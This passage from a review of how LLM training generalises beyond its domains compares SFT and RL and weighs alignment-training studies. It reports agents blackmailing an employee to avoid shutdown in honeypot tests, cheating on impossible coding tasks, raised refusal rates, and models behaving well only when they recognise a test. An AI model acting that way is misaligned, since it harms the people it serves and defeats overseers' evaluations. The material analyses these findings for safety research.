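| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 (one pass) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

A study that stopped after one pass would have reported small gains in programming and science and a loss in following instructions. By the end, all three scores were above the starting point. The model's answers to the science questions averaged about 23,000 tokens at step 20, compared with 1,000 before training and 9,000 at the end. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model first copies the length of the worked solutions and only later learns to use the steps in them. Very aggressive training schedules eventually lowered the scores again.

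The two studies differ in their models, data and tests, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. One plausible reason for their different results is that the card-game test contradicts its training data, while questions about chemistry don't contradict a set of mathematics problems. Every further example in which a king is worth 10 strengthens a habit that lowers the model's score on the card-game test.

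Ren and colleagues also trained the same model on Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, again with long worked solutions. Programming accuracy rose from 37.5 to 43.8 per cent. When they used human-written solutions of mixed quality to the original mathematics problems, programming accuracy fell to 20.4 per cent. The starting model also mattered. A version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every benchmark when trained on the good data. All of these runs used ordinary SFT, so the method alone can't explain why training transferred to other tasks in only some of them.

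### Giving both methods the same data

SFT and RL usually differ in the amount of training data as well as in how the model learns. In RL, a model might make eight attempts at each question, while SFT often uses one example answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to remove the difference in the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams.

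RL raised the average on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem reached 34.9 when the answers came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 38.7 when they came from the model that RL had produced. Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT datasets to match the number of attempts in RL. This gave about 138,000 answers, of which some 98,000 were wrong.

With the larger dataset, SFT on the RL model's answers scored 43.7, almost the same as RL. A mixture with 10 per cent of answers from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4. Hou and colleagues describe this as better generalisation than RL, but the difference is only 0.6 and each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so a fair summary is that the mixture did about as well as RL. They also did not measure variation between training runs, which the standard errors leave out. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gave a similar result,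 with 42.5 for RL and 42.6 for the best mixture.

The claim of parity depends on the source of the answers. SFT on the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone scored only 36.7. The better result came from training on answers written by the RL model, which suggests that much of RL's advantage lies in the examples it generates. A developer would still have to run RL first to get those examples.

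Part of the original gap may come from scoring failures rather than reasoning. In the comparison with one answer per problem, the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 per cent on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. Guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would give about 10 per cent. Scores that far below chance suggest that the scoring program often failed to extract an answer, much as in Lyu's study of boxed answers. These two benchmarks account for about 70 per cent of the gap between that model and the RL model.

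Hou and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model. Each question has *K* correct methods, and the SFT data mostly show one of them. RL rewards any correct answer, so it teaches all *K* methods about equally. SFT teaches each method according to how often it appears in the data. Each OOD test question can be solved by only one method. The error after RL is at most of order 1/*K*³. SFT does as well if each method the test requires makes up at least 1/log *K* of the training answers to its question. If each makes up 1/*K* or less, SFT succeeds at most half the time.

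The card game has the same feature, since many hands have several correct formulas. Jin and colleagues point out that SFT penalises a correct formula if the training example uses a different one. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often. That fits the theory, although larger datasets also differ in other ways.

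### What each side can still claim

The original study's measurements have held up well. Lin and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both reproduced the collapse of SFT under a changed rule. RL has also done better on other OOD tests. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) lists examples from document classification, translation and medical questions, with an 8-point advantage on the medical questions. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a consistent advantage for RL in models that handle both images and text. They attribute it to RL concentrating on examples of medium difficulty, again an explanation based on data. If a developer has a fixed prompt, short answers and no idea what will change, RL is probably the safer choice.

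The critics have shown that poor OOD performance isn't a fixed property of SFT. The same training objective gave good OOD results once the data included varied instructions, worked reasoning or many more answers. They haven't shown that SFT generally matches RL with the same compute. Two of the strongest SFT results relied on answers from models trained by RL. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods using the same questions and number of updates, and SFT on answers from a larger model beat RL on five reasoning benchmarks. However, they didn't match total compute, and they caution against generalising from the result.

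A failure on a held-out test shows that the behaviour did not carry over to that test under that training recipe. On its own, it can't show that the model memorised its training examples, that the model lacks the ability, or that the training method can't produce the behaviour.

### Tests to run after a failure

These explanations make different predictions, and most of them are cheap to check compared with the original training.

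| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | Give the model the start of training examples, and test it on new items under the training conditions | It reproduces the examples, and succeeds only on new items that closely resemble them |
| Ignored instructions | Score the same answers by the old rule | A high score |
| Answer format | Score the same answers with a more tolerant extractor | The score rises substantially |
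| Harder content | Change the rule and the difficulty separately | The model copes with the new rule but fails on harder items under the old one |
| Lost ability | Test the original model and earlier checkpoints | They do better than the final model |
| Too little training | Continue training and keep testing | The score recovers |
| Narrow training data | Retrain while varying whatever was fixed, then test a variation that is still new | The score rises |
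| The training method | Train with another method on matched data, with several seeds | The gap remains |

No single row is conclusive. For instance, a high score under the old rule shows that the model ignored the instructions, but it doesn't rule out that the model had memorized its solutions. That is why the larger Sokoban boards were needed.

The uncertainty team could begin with its existing car-repair answers. Suppose the graders marked the model down for recommending a mechanic, a habit it learned from medical training responses that recommended a doctor. The team can rescore the answers by the old standard, counting an answer as correct if it recommends a mechanic for an unsettled question or answers a settled one plainly. If the score jumps from 32 to 80 per cent, the model can tell which car questions lack information, and the team should vary its training responses. If the score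 stays near 32, the team should check whether the original model can identify the missing information when asked directly.

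## What success shows: alignment training tested outside its training domains

Suppose the uncertainty team varies its training responses, tests the new model on a fresh subject such as gardening, and finds that it handles 80 per cent of the questions properly. That score also needs explaining, because a model can do well on a new subject without having learned what the team wanted to teach. This matters a great deal in alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developer intends and depends on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Three projects published in 2026, one from OpenAI and two from researchers at Anthropic, report that good behaviour did carry over.

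### Training on advice, testing on actions

An AI agent acts through tools, such as an email account, instead of only replying to a user. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for harmful actions that agents take in certain invented scenarios. In the best-known scenario, an agent reads a company's email and learns that the company is about to shut the agent down and that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. The agent can then try to blackmail him.

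In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The three scenarios involved blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 was pre-trained before Anthropic published its work on agentic misalignment, so its pre-training data could not have included that work.

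| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

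The researchers wanted responses with better reasoning, so they generated them with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. In the resulting examples, the model explained why it declined, while in many of the earlier ones it simply didn't take the chance to misbehave.

The advice data look quite different from the test. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only discusses it. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to give automated defences more freedom to act without human approval. The model discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. The model isn't threatened in the conversation, and it has no tools it could use to do harm.

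A good score after this training is stronger evidence than the same score after training on similar scenarios. Let *G* be the hypothesis that the model learned a general disposition against such actions, and *N* the hypothesis that it learned a narrow rule covering only prompts like its training prompts. By Bayes' rule, a good score *S* changes the odds between them to

$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(N \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid N)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(N)}.$$

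Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with the general disposition has a 90 per cent chance of a good score. A model with only the narrow rule also has a 90 per cent chance if it was trained on scenarios similar to those in the test, because the rule covers the test prompts. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so a good score leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. If the model was trained on advice instead, the narrow rule doesn't cover the test prompts, and its chance of a good score might be 10 per cent. The same score then multiplies the odds in favour of the general disposition by nine.

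This argument works only against rules that fail on the test. Both the advice data and the honeypots present explicit ethical dilemmas. A model that learned to stop and deliberate whenever a goal in the prompt conflicts with a rule would do well on both, but might still cause harm where nothing in the prompt looks like a dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues also didn't design the advice data independently of the test. To generate the data, they began by giving a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

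The improvement depended far more on the content of the responses than on how much the prompts differed from the test. In the last step of making the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, close to the starting rate.

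### Why training near the test is risky

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios like the test can hide its misalignment without removing much of it. The model then still misbehaves elsewhere, but the test no longer detects this. They think it is reasonable to train directly against a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak, because the tested prompts are then the whole problem. But blackmail in a fictional company matters mainly as a sign of what a model might do in other situations.

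Their evidence comes from a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score.

The released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because the released models differ in many other ways.

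The main test has two weaknesses. It covers only three scenarios, and running each one thousands of times would give a precise figure for those three but reveal little about a fourth. The researchers also used it to improve their methods, trying several sets of added instructions and several versions of the advice data. They describe their usual process as iterating on solutions that generalise to a held-out evaluation. The three scenarios are therefore a development set by the standard applied to the car questions after ten rounds of work. The broader assessment is better evidence for transfer, provided it did not guide the same choices.

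Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people in up to 96 per cent of runs of that evaluation. Yet *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which looked for new failures, reports a scenario in which later Claude models intervened without permission, though openly, in 2 to 13 of 20 runs.

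Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on material even less like the test: documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment on a smaller model, the advantage from constitutional documents lasted through later RL. The model is very unlikely to have learned a narrow rule about honeypots from such material, so the fall is good evidence of transfer, though a model that blackmails someone in 19 per cent of runs is still far from safe.

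### Leaving health out, and training on health alone

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for fifteen traits they call beneficial, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that test each trait in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the reinforcement learning (RL) data, and the rest was ordinary RL data. The compute-matched baseline started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute on ordinary RL data alone.

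The trained model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, and the baseline scored 0.406. The researchers also ran 53 other evaluations, covering deception, cheating on tasks and medical advice, among other topics. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

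The count of 53 is impressive, but the results are not independent because every comparison involves the same two models. An accident in either training run could affect many of them at once. The error bars reflect variation between test items, not between training runs. Many of the evaluations also overlap with the training data in subject, since the trait conversations covered twelve domains.

Two narrower experiments address the overlap in subject between the training data and the evaluations. In one, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. The model still improved on ten evaluations of physical and mental health, including some that use criteria written by physicians.

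In the other experiment, the trait data were all health conversations, and the researchers tested the model on 19 evaluations outside health. The model beat the baseline on 17, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average improvement of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks that can lead a model to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, the rise from 0.840 to 0.877 could easily be due to chance.

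The health-only result is the more striking of the two. A model trained on medical conversations can pick up habits, such as telling people to see a doctor, that raise its score on other medical conversations. Habits this specific to medicine seem unlikely to stop it from rigging a programming test.

Neither experiment used a model that was new to the domain. According to the researchers' blog post, OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, so the first experiment excluded health only from the trait data.

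The compute-matched baseline makes this narrower exclusion useful, much as the untuned model did for the uncertainty team. Both models had the same earlier training and the same data for 95 per cent of the RL, so the difference between them must come from the other 5 per cent or from chance variation between runs. As with the car questions, the comparison can't show how a model with no earlier training on the subject would behave.

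The researchers also tested whether the conversations alone could explain the gains. They trained a control model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. This is close to an ideal matched control because only the reward changed. The researchers do not report an equivalent control for the health-only model.

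The trait-trained model also became more capable. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 0.234 to 0.305, and it gained 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these gains as reassurance that improving the model's behaviour did not make it less capable. The gains also make the result harder to interpret, because a model that is better at science will probably make fewer medical errors whatever traits it has. Greater general ability seems less likely to explain the drop in cheating.

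A test on a held-out subject can also still measure behaviour the model was trained on. A model rewarded for truthfulness about medicine and then tested for deception in its reasoning faces a new subject and format, but honesty helps in both training and the test. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies underlie many kinds of aligned behaviour. The experiments support transfer between behaviours that share such a tendency, but they give less reason to expect gains in behaviour unrelated to the fifteen traits.

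### The same fine-tuning, different values

The third project shows that success on a held-out domain can depend on the documents a model was trained on before fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about two different model specs, which are descriptions of how the model should behave. Both specs said the model should prefer some cheeses, such as cream cheese, to others, such as Brie. One spec explained this by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things.

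The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the model with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items. The model with the America documents took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The results held on average over four training seeds.

If the team had tested only the affordability model, it might have concluded that training on the cheese conversations teaches thrift. But the conversations fit either value, and also fit simply liking cream cheese. The uncertainty team's data are similarly ambiguous, because medicine, law and personal finance are all fields where professionals can be sued for bad advice. A model could learn to admit uncertainty whenever information is missing, or only on subjects where professionals routinely protect themselves with caveats. Which it learns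 may depend on its earlier training, so a good result with one starting model may not repeat with another.

Different values after identical fine-tuning do not prove that the documents changed what the fine-tuning taught. The documents might simply make a model more pro-American, with or without the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separate the two effects. Let *T* be how often a model expresses a value, with the first sign in the subscript showing whether it read the documents and the second whether it trained on the cheese conversations. They calculate

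$$I = T_{++} - T_{-+} - T_{+-} + T_{--}.$$

Suppose a model prefers the cheaper item 40 per cent of the time with neither kind of training, 45 per cent with the cheese conversations alone, 60 per cent with the documents alone and 65 per cent with both. Then *I* = 65 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 0. The cheese conversations add 5 points whether or not the model has read the documents, so the documents have not changed their effect. If the model trained on both reached 80 per cent instead, *I* would be 15 points, and the documents would have made the cheese conversations more effective at teaching thrift.

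Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models with both sets of documents, which gives twelve values of *I*. Six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had a clear effect for America (0.160) but none for affordability (−0.040, with an interval that just includes zero). In three of the six models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cheese conversations than with them. These results suggest that the documents often acted directly, but they don't refute the original finding, because each comes from a single training run and the team had to reconstruct some of the materials.

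Li and colleagues' more practical result holds up better. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, trained models on documents about the spec, and then fine-tuned them on short conversations without tools. Agentic misalignment fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Baines and colleagues reproduced these low rates. They then replaced 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the spec, and misalignment in the first model rose from 6 to 31 per cent. When that model was fine-tuned on the same mixture without first being trained on the documents, the rate was 65 per cent, so the documents still helped a lot.

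Baines and colleagues also built a test in which earlier knowledge should matter less. In an invented world of sea trade, a model assigns crews to voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by price. In every fine-tuning example, both methods pick the same crew. After reading documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90 per cent of cases where the methods disagreed. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour price over the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent.

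The two versions of the model discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. Both would have scored well on a held-out test of questions about the charter, although one had almost stopped following it.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples did favour the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. This shows transfer to rules absent from fine-tuning, but the transfer is far from reliable. Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI research in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later reasoning training.

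### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises that it is probably being tested. If alignment training teaches a model to behave well when a prompt looks like a test, the model's score on held-out tests will rise, but its behaviour with real users may not change. Holding out a domain does not help detect this problem, because the model can behave the same way in any domain where the prompts still look like tests.

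Training on thousands of invented temptations (honeypots) may well teach a model to recognize them, and there is reason to suspect this happened with the two models that Anthropic trained this way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on a similar three-scenario suite because the model so often said it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The reports don't compare these models with otherwise identical ones trained without honeypots, so they can't establish whether the honeypots were the cause.

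A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was less likely than its predecessor to mention that it was being tested, yet could often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the testing too often for the results to be reliable.

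*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which removing a model's awareness of being tested from its reasoning reliably increased misbehaviour. At least part of the good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on the model believing it was being tested.

The dependence may be accidental, if the model has learned to associate a certain style of prompt with cautious answers, or strategic, if it behaves well under observation in order to pursue something else later. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two look the same within the evaluation. More realistic tests would help with both, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that some awareness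 of being tested may be unavoidable. Developers probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that worry them most, so a model has good reason to doubt that such a task is real.

Well-known scenarios are a particular problem for these tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran two of the published agentic misalignment scenarios on four recent models and saw no harmful actions in 48 attempts. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

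Jagadeesh and colleagues address evaluation awareness by drawing 16 of their 53 evaluations from OpenAI's production traffic. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of these, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. Since the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points, the gain on the other 37, which are more artificial, must have been about 11.5. Evaluation awareness would produce that gap, but so would production prompts that leave less room for improvement, because ordinary users seldom tempt a model to cheat. The 3.6-point gain is the safer estimate of the improvement users would notice.

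### When the scoring favours a style

A held-out score can also rise because the model has adopted a style that graders like. Refusal is the simplest example in alignment tests, since a model that refuses everything never helps with anything harmful. The trait-trained model refused or partly refused in 23.9 per cent of cases on OpenAI's alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday conversations, it did so in 2.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent for the baseline.

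Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points on a 100-point scale. So refusals can't account for most of the improvement.

Hedging is harder to rule out. In one of the paper's examples, a user whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definite diagnosis, not a list of possibilities. The baseline answers that it is classic hay fever. The trait-trained model says that the pattern most strongly fits hay fever, adds that it can't diagnose anyone for certain online, and explains why an infection is less likely. A grader scoring the expression of uncertainty will prefer the second answer, though the user might reasonably prefer the first. But the researchers found especially large gains on measures of factual accuracy and avoiding errors, which a cautious tone alone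 would not produce.

The choice of scoring category can reverse a conclusion. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by RL on differently written sets of rules, then tests them for emergent misalignment. None gave answers that counted as egregiously misaligned, which on its own would suggest that the training had no such side effect. But when the paper also counts subtle misalignment, the rate is 15.0 to 40.5 per cent for the trained versions, compared with 1.0 per cent for the original. Some of the flagged answers were merely politically sensitive, so the higher figures may overstate the harm.

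### When the behaviour spreads where it is wrong

Even an honest, realistic test can mislead if it measures whether the trained behaviour appears but not whether it is appropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples that were acceptable in their own setting. One set covered animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models about people, for example in workplaces, where the same choice is discrimination.

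They built two more pairs in the same way. In one, the training examples recommended keeping or sharing research data, and the test questions were about personal data, such as data about an app's users. In the other, the training examples described dangerous acts in settings where they really occur, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and the test questions were about human safety. A language model judged the answers. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

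| Tested domain | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. It differs from emergent misalignment because the training data contain nothing harmful and the damage stays mostly within one domain. On three general alignment tests, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers at most 6.2 per cent of the time. A developer who read the training data and ran only those tests would have found little wrong.

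The usual remedy, mixing in general safety examples, did not reliably reduce the privacy problem, even when as many as 4,000 were added to the original training set of 1,000. Adding 50 good examples about privacy brought the rate back to where it was before fine-tuning. To use the second remedy, a developer has to know which domain is at risk.

These rates come from test questions that the researchers matched to the training examples, so they do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such harm. Shared wording explains only part of the effect, because the effect persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. They also found it with 391 examples they picked from Dolly, a public instruction-tuning dataset. In these examples, the model chooses between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Training on them made models more willing to choose between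 groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid, than training on 391 random examples from the same dataset did.

Before fine-tuning, the models' internal representations of the training questions and the matched test questions were very similar, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. This looks much like the process a developer hopes for when training on medicine improves answers about cars. In both cases, the model treats a new question like the ones it trained on, and whether it should do so depends only on the domain.

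A held-out test must therefore score the behaviour that is right for its own domain. Suppose the behaviour shown in training is right for 60 per cent of the questions in a new domain. A model that always behaves that way scores 100 per cent if graders look for resemblance to the training responses, but 60 per cent if they look for the right answer. In the gender-equality test, scoring for resemblance would count every discriminatory answer as successful transfer, so concept shift would make a harmful model look good. Concept shift can also make a useful model look bad if graders apply a new standard.

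The three alignment projects face this problem to different degrees. Blackmail is wrong in all of Anthropic's scenarios, so the right response is hard to dispute. Some of OpenAI's health tests use criteria that physicians wrote independently of the trait data. The cheese experiment measured only how far a value had spread, as intended. A model would get full marks for affordability if it preferred the cheaper of two climbing ropes, even though safety may matter more than price in that choice.

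The uncertainty team's test could reward misplaced caution. For example, a car owner might write that the brake pedal sinks to the floor and ask whether it is safe to drive to a garage. The right answer is no. If the model instead lists what it doesn't know about the car's age and mileage, and what an inspection might reveal, its answer will closely resemble the medical responses it trained on. A mechanic who has not read those responses should write the marking criteria, and the test should include enough questions like this one for misplaced caution to lower the score.

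## Distance between domains and prediction of transfer

Car repair is out of distribution for the uncertainty team's model, and so is a task in which the model orders the brake parts itself, but ordering parts is much further from the training set of 2,700 short questions about medicine, law and finance. A team that could measure this distance might be able to predict, without running the test, whether a behaviour will carry over. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a new domain, though researchers have had some success with pairs of domains they have already tested.

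### Degrees and directions

A test can differ from the training data in several ways at once. If a model was trained to answer single questions about car repair, questions about gardening change the subject, a forum thread changes the format, and a forty-page manual changes the length. A question about a rattling glovebox lowers the stakes, and letting the model order parts changes its role from adviser to agent.

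We can't tell whether a new subject or a new format is the larger change without knowing what the model learned. If it learned to hedge in response to long first-person stories, the hedging will carry over to a new subject but not to a new format. If it learned something about missing medical facts, the reverse is true.

Askin and colleagues measured the effects of subject and task separately. Besides their artificial world, they wrote ordinary prompts combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They fine-tuned each model on harmful responses in one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12. The harmful behaviour varied less across subjects than across tasks. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring gave far more harmful answers to tutoring requests, whatever the subject, than models trained on harmful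 critiques. A held-out subject is therefore probably an easier test than a held-out task. Steyvers and colleagues found much the same for stated confidence.

Some of the difference between tasks comes from the test prompts rather than from distance. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room for a harmful answer that still makes sense, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, and fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that left more. A low rate of harmful answers on a distant test may only mean that its prompts left little room for them.

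Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In one of their distillation experiments, the teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring, and its student gave harmful answers to 26 per cent of requests for sports summaries. When the teacher had learned to write harmful sports summaries, the student gave harmful answers to 8.5 per cent of requests for medical tutoring. A distance is the same in both directions, so no distance between the two sets of prompts could have predicted both results.

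Transfer also depends on the behaviour being trained. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the harmful models again on good responses, almost any combination of subject and task brought the rate of harmful responses close to zero, whichever combination had caused the harm. The prompts were as far apart as before, but good behaviour spread much more evenly than bad. The models' earlier safety training may explain this, because the second round of fine-tuning returned them to behaviour they had already learned.

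### Ways to measure distance

Classical theory does link distance to performance. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the guarantee:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D').$$

Here *f* is the model, *D* and *D*′ are the training and test distributions, and *d* is a distance between them. One choice for *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities *D* and *D*′ assign to the same set of items. If *d* is 0.4 and the model scores 85 per cent in distribution, the formula allows any test score from 45 to 100 per cent. Medicine and car repair share almost no questions, so *d* is close to 1 and the formula allows almost any score.

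Researchers most often rely on human categories to separate domains. A label such as "cars" or "finance" is easy to assign and interpret, but people agree only moderately on where such categories end, and the label doesn't measure how far apart two domains are. A label can also hide what changed. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted real messages to OpenAI's models by date and read a sample. The later messages were longer and gave more explicit instructions about format, so the difference between months was partly due to format.

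Text similarity measures can put a number on the distance between domains. Seegmiller and Preum used several, including MAUVE, which represents each text as a list of numbers and compares how those lists are distributed in two collections. A score of 1 means the collections look alike, and lower scores mean a larger shift. The researchers fine-tuned small models on messages from one period, user group or place, and tested them on messages from another. GPT-4o then judged whether each model's answer was better than that of an "oracle" model, whose training data included messages from the test domain.

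| Shift between training and test | MAUVE | Losses to the oracle | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Measured by MAUVE, a different user group is a slightly smaller shift than a later month, yet models lost to the oracle about twice as often when the user group changed. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the oracle for later months also trained on the earlier months and so had much in common with the model it was compared against. Comparing user groups with places avoids this problem. Their MAUVE scores differ by a factor of twelve, but their loss rates, which measure how often the oracle's answer was better and not by how much, are almost identical. Over time, both the measured shift and the losses grew as the delay grew. Text similarity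 may therefore be useful for comparing shifts of one kind, but it's a poor predictor of losses across different kinds.

A third option is to ask how familiar the test is to the model. For a text of *N* tokens *u*₁ to *u*_N, perplexity is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Bigr),$$

which is low when the model gives each token a high probability. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how far out of distribution a statement is. It supports this choice with OLMo, whose pre-training data are public: the model's perplexity on a statement closely tracked how common the statement's word sequences were in those data.

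That makes perplexity a reasonable measure of distance from pre-training, but the uncertainty team wants to know the distance from its 2,700 examples. The pre-training data includes a great deal about cars, so car questions will have low perplexity whether or not a habit learned from medicine extends to them. Seegmiller and Preum had a similar problem. Even when they computed perplexity with the fine-tuned models, it barely differed from its value on random samples, and they suspect the models' vast pre-training is why.

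All of these methods compare texts without considering what the fine-tuning teaches. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) proposes a method meant to account for this. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which usually responds to one theme. The method predicts which features fine-tuning will change, then estimates how closely those features relate to another domain, for example by checking how much their activity changes when the prompt includes worked examples from that domain. If the relation is close, fine-tuning should affect the domain strongly, but the effect can be harmful, as it was when training on animal breeding made models discriminate between people.

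### OpenAI's graded test

Researchers can also run several tests at increasing distances from the training domain to see where an effect stops. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, does this for an earlier finding by Tice and others that models misbehave more after training on documents about misbehaving AIs and less after training on documents about well-behaved ones.

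OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its small reasoning models. The first was midtrained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing. The second was midtrained on the same number of documents in which the AI does the wrong thing. The third had no midtraining. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. All three versions then went through the same reasoning training in mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training, and ended up about equally capable.

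| Test, from nearest to furthest | Difference between the versions |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used in creating the training documents | Clear: good-AI documents scored best, no documents next, bad-AI documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Smaller |
| Seven chat evaluations, including deception and blackmail | No consistent difference between good-AI and bad-AI documents; both matched or beat no documents |
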